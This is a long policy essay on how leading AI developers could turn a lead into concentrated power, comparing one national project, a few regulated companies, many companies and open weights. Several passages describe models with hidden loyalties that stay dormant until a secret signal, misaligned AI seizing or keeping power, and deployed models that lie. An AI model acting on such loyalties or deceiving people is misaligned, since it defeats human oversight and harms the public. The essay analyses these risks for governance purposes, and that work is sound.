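A leading AI company would probably gain more influence from a government's dependence on it than from spending on lobbyists. A government that protects its networks with one company's models will hesitate to fine that company, and its officials may need the company's staff to explain what the models can do. Regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, is more likely when officials have nobody else to ask. Officials are bolder when they have another supplier, as in the US administration's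 dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

At the extreme, a developer would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overrule every rival, including governments. It would need AI far beyond human ability, and would have to turn that into weapons, factories, persuasion or control of other people's computers before anyone stopped it. If each of the five steps had an even chance of following the one before, the chance of getting this far would be about 3%. But the steps aren't independent, since very fast AI research would make all the others easier, and a leader whose AI could take over computer networks might not need customers or lobbyists. Much of the harm could also come earlier, because a company could become impossible to regulate with far less power than this.

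### If the first project could decide for everyone

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, explains how, if alignment works, the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it.

1. The project must decide whom its AI finally obeys, and the obvious answer is the project's own board.
2. AGI improves itself so quickly that it soon becomes superintelligence, which the same board controls.
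3. Unless others act fast, the project can automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence.
4. The project could still give power back, for example by publishing the model's weights, but only if it chose to.

Whether a lead would result in a world government depends on how fast AI improves, how long the fast improvement lasts, and how little the leading project needs outside suppliers. Forethought considers an "intelligence explosion" fairly likely but says only that nobody can rule out a very fast, sustained and concentrated one. That is a good reason to prepare for a world government, but only weak evidence that there will be one.

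A private company is the least likely to get this far. Its government starts with far more force and can monitor the company or take it over. A single government's project would be harder to stop, but other countries could threaten war or refuse to supply parts for making chips. A consortium of governments that included the whole chip supply chain would be even harder to threaten.

Yet Forethought thinks the possibility of a world government makes a government-led project more desirable. Company boards aren't designed to hold political power, and a chief executive might ignore the board once the AI was powerful enough. Forethought would prefer a group of democratic countries, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. The countries would govern under a temporary agreement. Their votes would be weighted but fixed, so that no country could gain votes by creating millions of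 digital citizens. Countries outside the project would get large benefits and guarantees of sovereignty, so they would have less reason to steal the model or attack.

Forethought holds these views weakly and says they don't settle what would be best overall. They also conflict somewhat with its own analysis, since putting governments in charge from the start removes the strongest check on a company. Forethought replies that a government would take over anyway, but hastily and without involving other countries. That may be right, but it is a better argument for preparing for a government takeover than for putting governments in charge from the start.

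Forethought also argues that moving from one ruler to a government representing 100 million people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while including the whole world adds only about one more. Counting this way makes excluding more than seven billion people seem minor, though those people may disagree.

A more general argument against letting anyone hold so much power, however good their intentions, concerns freedom. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls people dominated if someone else could interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. Tenants whose landlord can evict them at any moment aren't secure just because the landlord is kind. A project that could overrule every government would put everyone in the tenants' position without their consent.

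Power could also change the people who hold it. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others who can object, refuse or leave. A group that needs nobody loses that pressure, and an institution that expects to become that powerful will attract people who want power. A developer's good record while it has rivals is therefore limited evidence of how it would behave without them. Even if a single project licensed its model to many companies, it would still control the licences. A reckless race with no common safety standards might be worse, but these risks count against centralisation even when everyone involved means well.

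### How a small group could seize power

A developer might be careful as a whole while a few people inside it, or in the government it works with, plan to seize power. Coups have always needed the help of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse to go along. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove the need for their help.

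A head of state or military commander could replace people with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Davidson and his colleagues want governments to require official AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised model can't control them all.

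The people who build AI could also give it a hidden loyalty. An army might test a model, find nothing wrong and install it in its robots, which would later act on behalf of the people who trained it. If the model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. The proposed remedy is for auditors to search models for hidden loyalties, with security measures to stop insiders from tampering with training. This is the least technically certain of the remedies, because a model can behave normally until it receives a signal that only its makers know.

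A few senior people could also keep powerful abilities to themselves. With exclusive access to superhuman strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking, they could build up their power until a coup became possible. Davidson and his colleagues propose sharing the most capable systems with several groups that can check one another, and overseeing more closely how developers use their own models. A legislature, for example, needs to be able to defend itself against a president's AI. Developers can share access with such groups without publishing the weights, which would also give criminals a copy.

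Successful alignment would make some of these plots easier. An AI that reliably does what its developer intends is safer than one with goals of its own, but it is also more useful for seizing power. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to control it, so a misaligned system could keep the power for itself. People who worry mainly about losing control of AI therefore also have a reason to support safeguards against coups.

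### Why secrecy makes both dangers worse

Seizing power is easier if outsiders don't know what a developer's best models can do. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) guesses that the public usually hears about a frontier ability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects developers to keep AGI secret for longer, because they will fear a public backlash, tougher competition and a shutdown, and will need fewer employees who might talk.

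A few dozen people would then have to find out whether the system was aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks they would most likely end up trusting a misaligned system. If the system were aligned, the same few people would have unprecedented power over everyone else. They might plan to give up that power, but fear that a backlash would put them on trial for their earlier reckless decisions. They might then ask their AI how to avoid that.

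Kokotajlo expects the developer to tell the White House about its secret project. A president who first hears about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already knows is more likely to treat the whistleblower as a traitor. On this view, briefing the government doesn't necessarily make a company more accountable, because the company may only gain a powerful partner in keeping the secret.

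He once thought that openness would intensify the race, and that the best protection was for good people to reach AGI first. He now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway, and the Chinese government to find out what is happening. He notes that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The argument is less convincing for American competitors, who probably know less about each other than Soviet spies knew about the bomb, so an announcement could still make them race harder.

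Kokotajlo would keep the weights secret but publish much of the rest. Once a company's models reached a set level of ability, it would report the test scores of its best models, released or not. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in use inside the company. The company would also publish its argument for why the models were safe, and let employees criticise that argument in public without approval. Some of the researchers would surely try to misuse their access, so the monitoring would have to be very good. Publishing test scores would be much easier, and could by itself make a sudden leap in ability harder to hide.

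### What outsiders can see now

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, in offerings that could break records, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). So at least two leading developers still wanted outside money and were competing for it. Companies that sell shares in the United States must also publish audited accounts, which report their revenue and whether any one customer provides 10% or more of it. These figures are a better guide to dependence than market share, which can vary widely depending on whether it is measured by users, business spending or computing power.

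American companies must also report every quarter what they spend on federal lobbying. A sharp rise would be worth noticing, but the totals leave out campaign spending and the free advice companies give officials who lack their own experts.

Money is also a poor measure of the power of models that a company doesn't sell, such as the one behind most of the damage at Hugging Face. Released models can have hidden abilities too. Axios reported that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but at first give only trusted testers its strongest hacking abilities, because the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. This precaution was reasonable, but it let OpenAI choose who got those abilities, and ordinary customers who used Astra every day couldn't have discovered how capable it was.

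### The cryptographic findings of 2026

In December 2026, the public learned that AI companies had been keeping a more important secret about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Developers sometimes publish such findings. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a serious attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could safely publish the details.

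*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been in private talks with the US administration since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and communications security agency, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They hadn't broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and some intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether every company complied.

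The news came out in a confusing order. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that Anthropic first published a theoretical attack on newer, "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that two days later, on December 2, the NSA told operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum cryptography faster. The agency cited private disclosures from AI companies. Anthropic and seven other technology companies supported the call in their *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). On the same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin plunged that week, and cybersecurity stocks soared.

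On December 5, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses were unrelated to the attack Anthropic had just published. The companies had promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat, and that they would withhold their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

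A day later, the public still didn't know which standards had the weaknesses or how serious they were. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the resulting speculation, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days. The best confirmation came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the NSA had briefed the centre, whose chief technical officer called the discovery new and valid. But this was one government agency vouching for what another had told it, and outside cryptographers couldn't check for themselves.

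The companies had a good reason to stay quiet, because publishing an attack before anyone could replace the vulnerable systems would mainly have helped criminals and spies. They told the government, supported the switch to safer standards and moved their own switch up to the first half of 2027. A developer trying to exploit the weaknesses would have had little reason to take any of these steps.

Still, a few companies and part of the executive branch knew for roughly three to six months about a danger to systems that everyone relies on, and decided among themselves when to tell the public. Someone who knew could have bet against Bitcoin before the market heard. There is no sign that anyone did, but the public had to trust the people who knew. The NSA also has mixed motives, because it defends American communications but benefits when other countries' codes are weak. The companies could have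 kept their methods secret and still warned the public sooner that their models were making unexpected progress.

VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how the government and the companies handled the encryption problem. These interventions show that the state still has power over even the leading developers. But nobody can challenge a decision they don't know about, and an administration could use the same secrecy to favour a company it likes.

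More restrictions may follow. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* says the options include security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limits on what commercial users can do. Such rules could keep attacks from people who would misuse them. They would also leave fewer people able to check the companies' claims and give companies that already had clearances an advantage over those that didn't.

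### Why a lead might stay short

The cryptography case gives sceptics some support. OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses within months of each other, so neither was the only company able to do this. Both companies point out that American labs aren't the only ones doing research, and argue that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have an interest in continuing their research, but if they are right, a secret discovery gives only a short head start.

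A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that one project could leap ahead in secret. The commenter thinks this would require an abrupt jump, not just steady acceleration, and expects a lot of competition for something so valuable. But a leader doesn't need an abrupt jump if it can stay faster than everyone else. If it moved twice as fast as its rivals, after one year it would have gained a lead equal to a year of their progress.

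Rivals can also catch up by copying. They can distil a model they have access to, hire people who know how it works, or steal it. Jordan, in *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, imagines an extreme case in which anyone can easily steal any model. Training one first would then bring no profit or military advantage, so few people would invest in it. Good security is part of being careful, but it also makes a lead last longer, so a developer that becomes much harder to steal from needs stronger checks of other kinds. A developer can also extend its lead by never letting rivals use a model, because they then can't distil it.

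Open weights also limit the harm a company can do by changing its terms, because it can't cut customers off from a model they already have. But customers still need chips to run the model, and it may be well behind the frontier. At the current pace, a published model that lags by 6 to 12 months can do tasks only a third to a tenth as long as those the best models can do.

Governments are the strongest obstacle to a company turning its lead into power, because they have armies and courts and can seize its data centres. This protects the public from a company that defies the state. It protects them much less if the company and the state work together, the case that most worries Kokotajlo. Officials also have to notice the danger in time, and they may have to rely on the company's own account of what its unreleased models can do.

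The sceptics are probably right that no developer is close to a decisive strategic advantage today, but their case is weaker for smaller kinds of power. A company with a lead of only three months can still choose who gets dangerous abilities and influence what the public hears about them.

### Warning signs

Outsiders can't inspect a secret model, but they can watch for its effects. Each of the signs below could have an innocent explanation, so it makes sense to ask the developer about it before assuming wrongdoing.

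| Sign | Where to look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's gap over the next developer grows for a year or more | Repeated independent tests, ideally including unreleased models | A rival has delayed a model to make it safer |
| The public hears about new abilities later and later | Dates in research papers, incident reports and evaluators' reports | Defenders need time to fix something |
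| A company keeps buying chips but stops selling its best models | Accounts and data centre construction, compared with product releases | The models are too dangerous or expensive to sell |
| A government agency can't work without one supplier | Contracts, and large customers listed in accounts | No other supplier yet meets its security standards |
| A developer refuses to let outsiders look for hidden loyalties or see how its staff use its models | The terms it offers evaluators, and their complaints | It is protecting trade secrets, though confidentiality rules could do that |
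| Officials block or approve models in secret | Legislative hearings, court cases and whistleblowers | Publishing the reason would reveal a weakness |

Several signs together are more worrying than any one alone. For example, if the leading developer stays silent for longer as its lead grows, the tests that outsiders rely on may be missing most of that lead. It also helps to ask when the reason for a secret will end. Once the world has replaced the vulnerable cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic will have much less reason to withhold what they found and when they found it. If they still won't explain, that will be another warning sign.

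## Choosing how many developers should be at the frontier

How much power a leading developer gains depends on whether anyone else can do what it does, and governments can influence this. They could put all frontier development into one national project, let a few companies continue under strict rules, or encourage many companies to compete. They could also support open weights, so that anyone with enough chips can run a powerful model.

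The United States has a few frontier companies and has so far regulated them fairly lightly. Some people expect much more government control. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no startup could handle superintelligence. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that President Trump has raised the idea of partial government ownership of leading AI companies, which would give the state a stake without merging them. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer objects that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs.

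A president might be able to centralise frontier AI development without nationalising any companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept defence contracts and gives it some control over essential supplies. If the government took most of the available computing power, it could in effect ban frontier training outside its own project. This might not succeed unless Congress and the courts agreed.

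### What one project would change

The fullest analysis of the choice is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. They use "centralising" to mean merging all the American projects or closing all but the leading one, so that only one does pretraining. They still count companies as separate projects even if each needs official permission to train a model.

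A single project would have no domestic rival, so it would have less reason to cut corners. Davidson and Hadshar think this benefit is smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulation could slow separate companies. Competition also gives companies reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research.

The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Pooling America's chips would probably speed up its project, and a bigger lead would let it slow down later, when AI was most dangerous. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* that putting the computing power under one organisation would bring larger models forward by about a year. But bureaucracy and a loss of new ideas could cancel out much of that gain. China might respond by pooling its own chips, trying harder to steal the model,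 or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. If the government had created the project to beat China, pausing might be politically difficult however large its lead.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives even more weight to the danger that other countries might see a national project as a threat to their security and sovereignty, and respond by racing or threatening conflict.

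A single project could also be easier or harder to protect from theft than several companies. It would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without such help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. But the government could help several companies, or require them all to meet a high standard. A national project would also be a more tempting target, and China might attack it before its defences were ready. If it grew much larger than the companies it replaced, it would have more staff for spies to recruit. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that centralising would make the weights more difficult to steal but China would try harder to steal them, so it would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China.

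They find that the clearest drawback of having a single project is the loss of checks on power. Without rival projects, fewer people would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, such as a hidden loyalty in a model. The project wouldn't need to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can give one project much more attention than each of five. Rules could help, for example by letting many companies sell the project's models and forbidding the project to lobby or invest in the media. But the project wouldn't have to sell its models to survive, as a company with competitors does, so it would sell them only as long as someone enforced the rule.

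Davidson and Hadshar tentatively conclude that centralising would be bad overall, because of the power it would concentrate. They are very uncertain, and list what could change their minds:

- Good enough security turns out to be possible for one project but not for several.
- Regulation fails to stop American companies from racing dangerously.
- China can't speed up much in response, perhaps because it lacks chips, so America's lead grows.
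- Someone designs a reliable way for a single project to share its AI and prevent a coup.
- AI takeover, or the spread of weapons that could end civilisation, proves a much bigger danger than concentrated power.
- The single project that is politically achievable is a good one, or the achievable way of regulating several companies is bad.
- Centralisation is going to happen whatever anyone does.

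They doubt that a single project is inevitable. Training may become so expensive that few companies can afford it, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, there is room for at least two projects. The government can also get involved through contracts and partnerships without merging the companies. Above all, they think a well-run version of either arrangement would be so much better than a badly run one that improving both is more useful than campaigning for either.

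### More projects, more gambles

A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's LessWrong essay compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned AIs. Every extra project means more draws. The commenter thinks attack is easier than defence, so a misaligned AI could destroy humanity even if an equally capable aligned one were protecting it. If so, it is important to draw as few balls as possible, even when nobody is racing. If each project independently has a 5% chance of building a catastrophically misaligned system, the chance that at least one does so is 5% with one project, about 14% with three and about 26% with six.

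Davidson replies that one good project could also save the rest. It might find and share a way to align AI, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AIs seek power, or prove that a company can develop AI safely and still make money. He thinks this effect outweighs the danger of having more projects for now, but that the danger could easily become the stronger of the two once AI can design world-ending weapons. Hadshar adds that a misaligned AI with no powerful rivals would be more worrying than one surrounded by aligned systems.

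Both arguments depend on the projects differing from each other. Companies that train similar models with similar methods will tend to succeed or fail together. A fourth company would then add less danger than the urn analogy implies, but it would also be less likely to find something the other three had missed.

The same commenter applies this arithmetic to theft. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the model from one central project, but only a 33% chance at each of three less prominent companies. A thief who tries all three has about a 70% chance of succeeding. To bring that down to 50%, each company would have to cut its risk of theft to about 21%. These odds are made up, but they show that each of several companies would need much better security than a single project to keep the overall risk the same. The authors reply that security only has to be good enough, and that the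 US government could probably provide a very high standard for two to five projects.

Another commenter thinks the verdict depends on a low estimate of the chance of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. If a takeover is likely, it hardly matters which humans would otherwise have held the power. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and admit they haven't modelled the trade-off against concentrated power. They reply that a higher estimate wouldn't settle the question, because centralising could intensify the race with China and so make a takeover more likely.

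This reply works only if China responds strongly. If China can't, a higher estimate of takeover risk does favour a single project. Davidson later moved slightly towards the critics after conversations that made him more worried about racing. He wrote that two projects are probably better than either one or six.

### Who would make the decisions

A single project would have only one set of managers. A commenter points out that progress depends on thousands of small choices about whom to hire, what data to collect and which experiments to run, and that the best of several competing companies will probably make these choices better than a single organisation would. Having only one project is also a risk for safety, because if it backs the wrong approach to alignment, nobody else at the frontier is working on a different one.

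Others in the discussion argue about nuclear fusion. One says that progress became very slow after supporters of one large reactor design won most of the government funding. Another replies that the necessary magnets and electronics didn't exist yet, so the example doesn't prove much.

Some commenters want centralisation because it would slow AI development, leaving more time for alignment. Davidson finds this reasonable but would rather slow down deliberately at the dangerous moments than rely on bureaucracy, which also makes people worse at their jobs. A deliberate pause would be easier with a single project, because its researchers could investigate a warning sign without worrying that an American rival would overtake them, and they would have fewer people to convince. But one commenter expects that a project launched soon would be led by someone who didn't understand or care about the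 dangers, in which case there would be no pause.

Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralise, suggests how to make a centralised project safer. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block new training runs. Engineers as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage, and staff who raised safety concerns would have a right to have them resolved.

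These are good ideas, but Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a project from ignoring such checks once it became powerful enough. Congress could cut off its funding, though that would work only while the project still needed the money.

### When one project would be worth the risk

If the choice depends only on the risks of losing control of AI and of somebody using it to seize power, one project is worth having only if:

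(fall in the chance of losing control × harm of losing control) > (rise in the chance of a power grab × harm of a power grab)

All the numbers in the table are invented. Losing control counts as 100 units of harm, and a power grab counts as 60 because people might eventually recover their freedom after one. In both columns, having a single project cuts the chance of losing control by a quarter and raises the chance of a power grab from 4% to 10%.

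| Invented numbers | Someone very worried about losing control | Someone less worried |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing control with several companies | 30% | 8% |
| Chance of losing control with one project | 22.5% | 6% |
| Benefit of one project (fall × 100) | 7.5 units | 2 units |
| Cost of one project (6-point rise × 60) | 3.6 units | 3.6 units |
| Better choice | One project | Several companies |

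The two people disagree only about how dangerous AI is without the project. The project is worth doing only if it lowers the chance of losing control by more than 3.6 percentage points. That is 12% of the danger for the person who starts from a 30% chance, but 45% for the person who starts from 8%, which is a lot to expect from a reorganisation.

Better checks on the project could change the answer too. If they held the rise in the chance of a power grab to 2 points, the expected harm from that rise would fall to 1.2 units, and even the less worried person should prefer one project. But if the project provoked China so much that the chance of losing control rose, both dangers would be worse, so no way of weighing the harms could justify the project.

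### One project for pretraining only

Davidson and Hadshar mention a possible compromise, which a comment under their essay describes in more detail. One closely monitored project would do all the pretraining, test the models for catastrophic risks, and do only the further training needed for those two jobs. The law would forbid it to do anything else. More than five companies would adapt its models, test them for particular uses and compete to sell them.

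No American company would then be racing to pretrain a bigger model. The project couldn't design products for its own benefit, charge the public monopoly prices or spend huge profits on lobbying. The law would presumably also have to limit what the project charged the companies, since they would have no other supplier.

But the project could still train AI agents to do research, which is how a lead could start turning into power. It might keep its best model to itself unless the law set a deadline for sharing it. A hidden loyalty in the shared model could also spread to every company's products. Even according to the comment, someone still has to work out whether the limits would hold.

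This would not end all racing either, because companies could compete to improve the model after pretraining. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay had little effect on the timetable partly because post-training work continued.

### A few companies or many

If a single project is too dangerous, adding the first rival probably matters most. It gives customers and the government an alternative, and employs people who can recognise false safety claims. A second or third rival makes it harder for the companies to collude. By the sixth, the added benefits are small, while each new company makes racing worse, as in Gan's model, and gives thieves another target.

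It may be hard to have many frontier companies anyway. Konwinski writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars. A government that wanted ten such companies would probably have to subsidise some of them, which would speed up the race.

Keeping a few companies close in capability is more practical. Davidson and Hadshar suggest making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader could also be required to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts improvements in methods as well as chips. These rules would limit how far ahead any company could get and reduce the reward for leading, which is useful if that reward is what makes companies race. But rivals would need to protect the weights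 they bought as securely as the leader protects its own, or the sales would make the weights easier to steal.

The government could also require every company to get approval before training a much more capable model. The commenter who proposed the urn calls this centralisation in all but name, since one authority would decide who may train what. Davidson disagrees, because no single project would have sole control of the technology. Davidson seems right as long as the companies can challenge the authority's decisions in court. If they can't, a president could use the approvals to choose the winner.

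### Spreading capability

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, thinks restricting powerful AI to a few companies is itself a threat to safety. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) responded to proposals for licensing frontier models. He argued that anyone with a model's weights has far more power than someone who can only use the model through a restricted service, because they can retrain it, study how it works and use it to build the next one. He thought licences would protect that advantage, and that people who wanted power would try to steal the weights or take over the organisations that had them. He also warned that the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.

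Howard would regulate dangerous uses of AI, not its development, and require companies to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure. He would support open-source models because most people aren't malicious and many experts could use the models to find and counter threats. He admits that open source is "not a silver bullet".

Howard's warning about the people who control the full model has held up well, but parts of his argument have not. He claimed that developing a model can't be harmful because the model does nothing until someone uses it, yet the Hugging Face incident happened during testing. He also cited an estimate that transformative AGI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043 to show that there was plenty of time. That estimate now looks far too confident.

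Open weights also don't put everyone at the frontier. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* estimates, from results on 17 tests, that it is roughly 4 to 6 months when the test questions are public, but 8 to 10 when they are private. Developers can train for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide.

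A few months may still be too little time for defenders. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, treats open models' lag in hacking ability as time to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the institute found this lag had shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7, and that users can easily bypass open models' safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model used Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

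Defenders use open-weight models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an earlier version of GLM to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more probably depends on how quickly defenders can install fixes, so a legislator who favours open weights should also want to fund faster repairs at hospitals and other slow-moving institutions.

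Publishing a model's weights differs from the other arrangements mainly in that it can't be undone. A government can revoke a company's licence, but it can't delete every copy of the weights. It also can't prevent publication abroad, and many of the best open models are Chinese. American regulators therefore have to assume that everyone will have access to fairly capable models, while still discouraging the release of the most dangerous ones.

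In July 2026, Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, proposed a more cautious way to spread capability. He takes the risk of AI-assisted weapons seriously and doesn't want unconditional openness, but he objects to a few companies deciding who may work at the frontier. His example is a policy under which Anthropic could silently make its product worse for users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but he thinks it should never have assumed the decision was its to make.

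Konwinski wants a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, that gives independent scientists frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. It resembles the public-interest institutions that Asawa and Gonzalez propose. He accepts that it couldn't match the budgets of the largest labs, and hopes that having less money would push it towards ideas those labs overlook. It probably couldn't replace a leading company's product, so it would do little to limit market power. But it would train experts whose careers didn't depend on the companies, which could make it a strong check on false claims.

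The four arrangements compare roughly as follows.

| | One national project | A few regulated companies | Many companies | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing at home | Least | Moderate, and rules can reduce it | Most | Closed developers must hurry to stay ahead |
| Racing with China | Could widen the lead or provoke China | Companies can slow down together under one rule | Hard to slow everyone down | China can use the same models |
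| Security against theft | Best defences, most tempting target | Good if the government helps | Thieves can pick the weakest company | No protection, since anyone can copy the weights |
| Checks on power | Only its own rules and the rest of government | Rivals and regulators | Many rivals | Nobody can cut users off, but their models are months behind |
| Quality of decisions | Easy to pause, but a mistake affects everything | Several approaches, few people to persuade | Most approaches, hardest to coordinate | Most outside scrutiny, but no way to undo a release |

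On present evidence, two to four regulated companies and a research commons look like the best choice. At least one company could then replace or expose the leader, and there would be few enough companies for a government to protect them and slow them down together. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of losing control of AI could reasonably prefer a single project, but should insist that Congress set up strong checks before it starts.

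### Spreading alignment methods instead

The dilemma would be much less severe if every frontier developer knew how to align its models. Safety would no longer depend on which company was ahead, so the public could have competition without trusting the least skilled competitor. Sharing a method for making AI reliable is also less dangerous than sharing a powerful model, because the method doesn't give criminals a powerful tool.

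Commercial secrecy is the most obvious obstacle, because methods that make a model follow instructions reliably also make it a better product. The commenter who proposed the urn complains that companies mostly publish safety research with no direct application, such as studies of what happens inside a model, and keep more useful techniques secret. Davidson concedes that companies have commercial reasons not to share, although he thinks sharing would fit many of their stated missions. A race to the top may spread safety policies, but a company can copy a policy without learning the training methods behind a safe model.

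It may also be hard to tell whether a method works. The commenter expects that fewer than 500 people, and possibly none, could verify a technical argument that one family of AI systems was aligned and another wasn't. Davidson replies that most people could rely on the judgement of a regulator or a government testing institute, as they do in other fields. That would help only if the regulator employed some of the few people who understood the argument.

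Customers probably won't force companies to adopt better methods. Davidson expected them to prefer aligned AI because they would benefit from it directly. The commenter later pointed out that many people, including the commenter, had switched to more capable models that blatantly lied, and Davidson agreed that this was slight evidence against his view. Customers might find an AI with hidden goals even harder to avoid, because it could behave well in everyday use.

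A paper can't convey everything a careful developer knows. Davidson himself says that developing AI safely depends on competence, sensible priorities and good processes as well as the right values. A method that works on one company's model may also fail on another trained on different data, or on the next generation of the same model. Companies may therefore need to share staff and test results as well as written methods.

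Even a method that transfers perfectly helps only developers who choose to use it. If it is slow or expensive, a company in a close race may skip it. Labs may also speed up once the danger falls, and an aligned AI could still help someone seize power. Rules are therefore still necessary, although sharing methods reduces the need for a careful leader.

Sharing safety methods that work on other developers' models is the best use a careful developer could make of its lead for the public. Governments could pay for methods that companies would otherwise keep secret. A research commons, which would have no product to protect, could develop others if it had access to frontier models for testing. A second developer could test whether a method transfers by applying it to its own model while independent evaluators checked the results. Legislators could require this test of any developer that asks for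 help in staying ahead.

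## Binding the leader through its own ownership and board

A developer that wants help staying ahead can offer to limit itself without waiting for a law. It can write a mission into its charter, let outsiders choose its directors, or give a safety committee the right to block a release. Each of these measures takes some decisions away from people who would profit from making them badly. The measures protect the public only if the holders of these new rights would use them and the company can't easily take them back.

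### Charters, policies and public benefit status

A charter is the founding document that a company files with a state, usually Delaware for large American companies. Shareholders normally elect the directors, the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the company. The board must propose any change to a Delaware charter, and holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it, unless the charter sets stricter requirements. A company policy is much easier to change. Anthropic wrote its own scaling policy, so it could loosen its promise to pause without a shareholder vote.

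Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial business are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must consider more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares, says its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains that public benefit status protects directors from angry investors if they put safety ahead of returns. But because the law doesn't rank the three considerations when they conflict, directors who put returns ahead of safety would usually have a good defence too.

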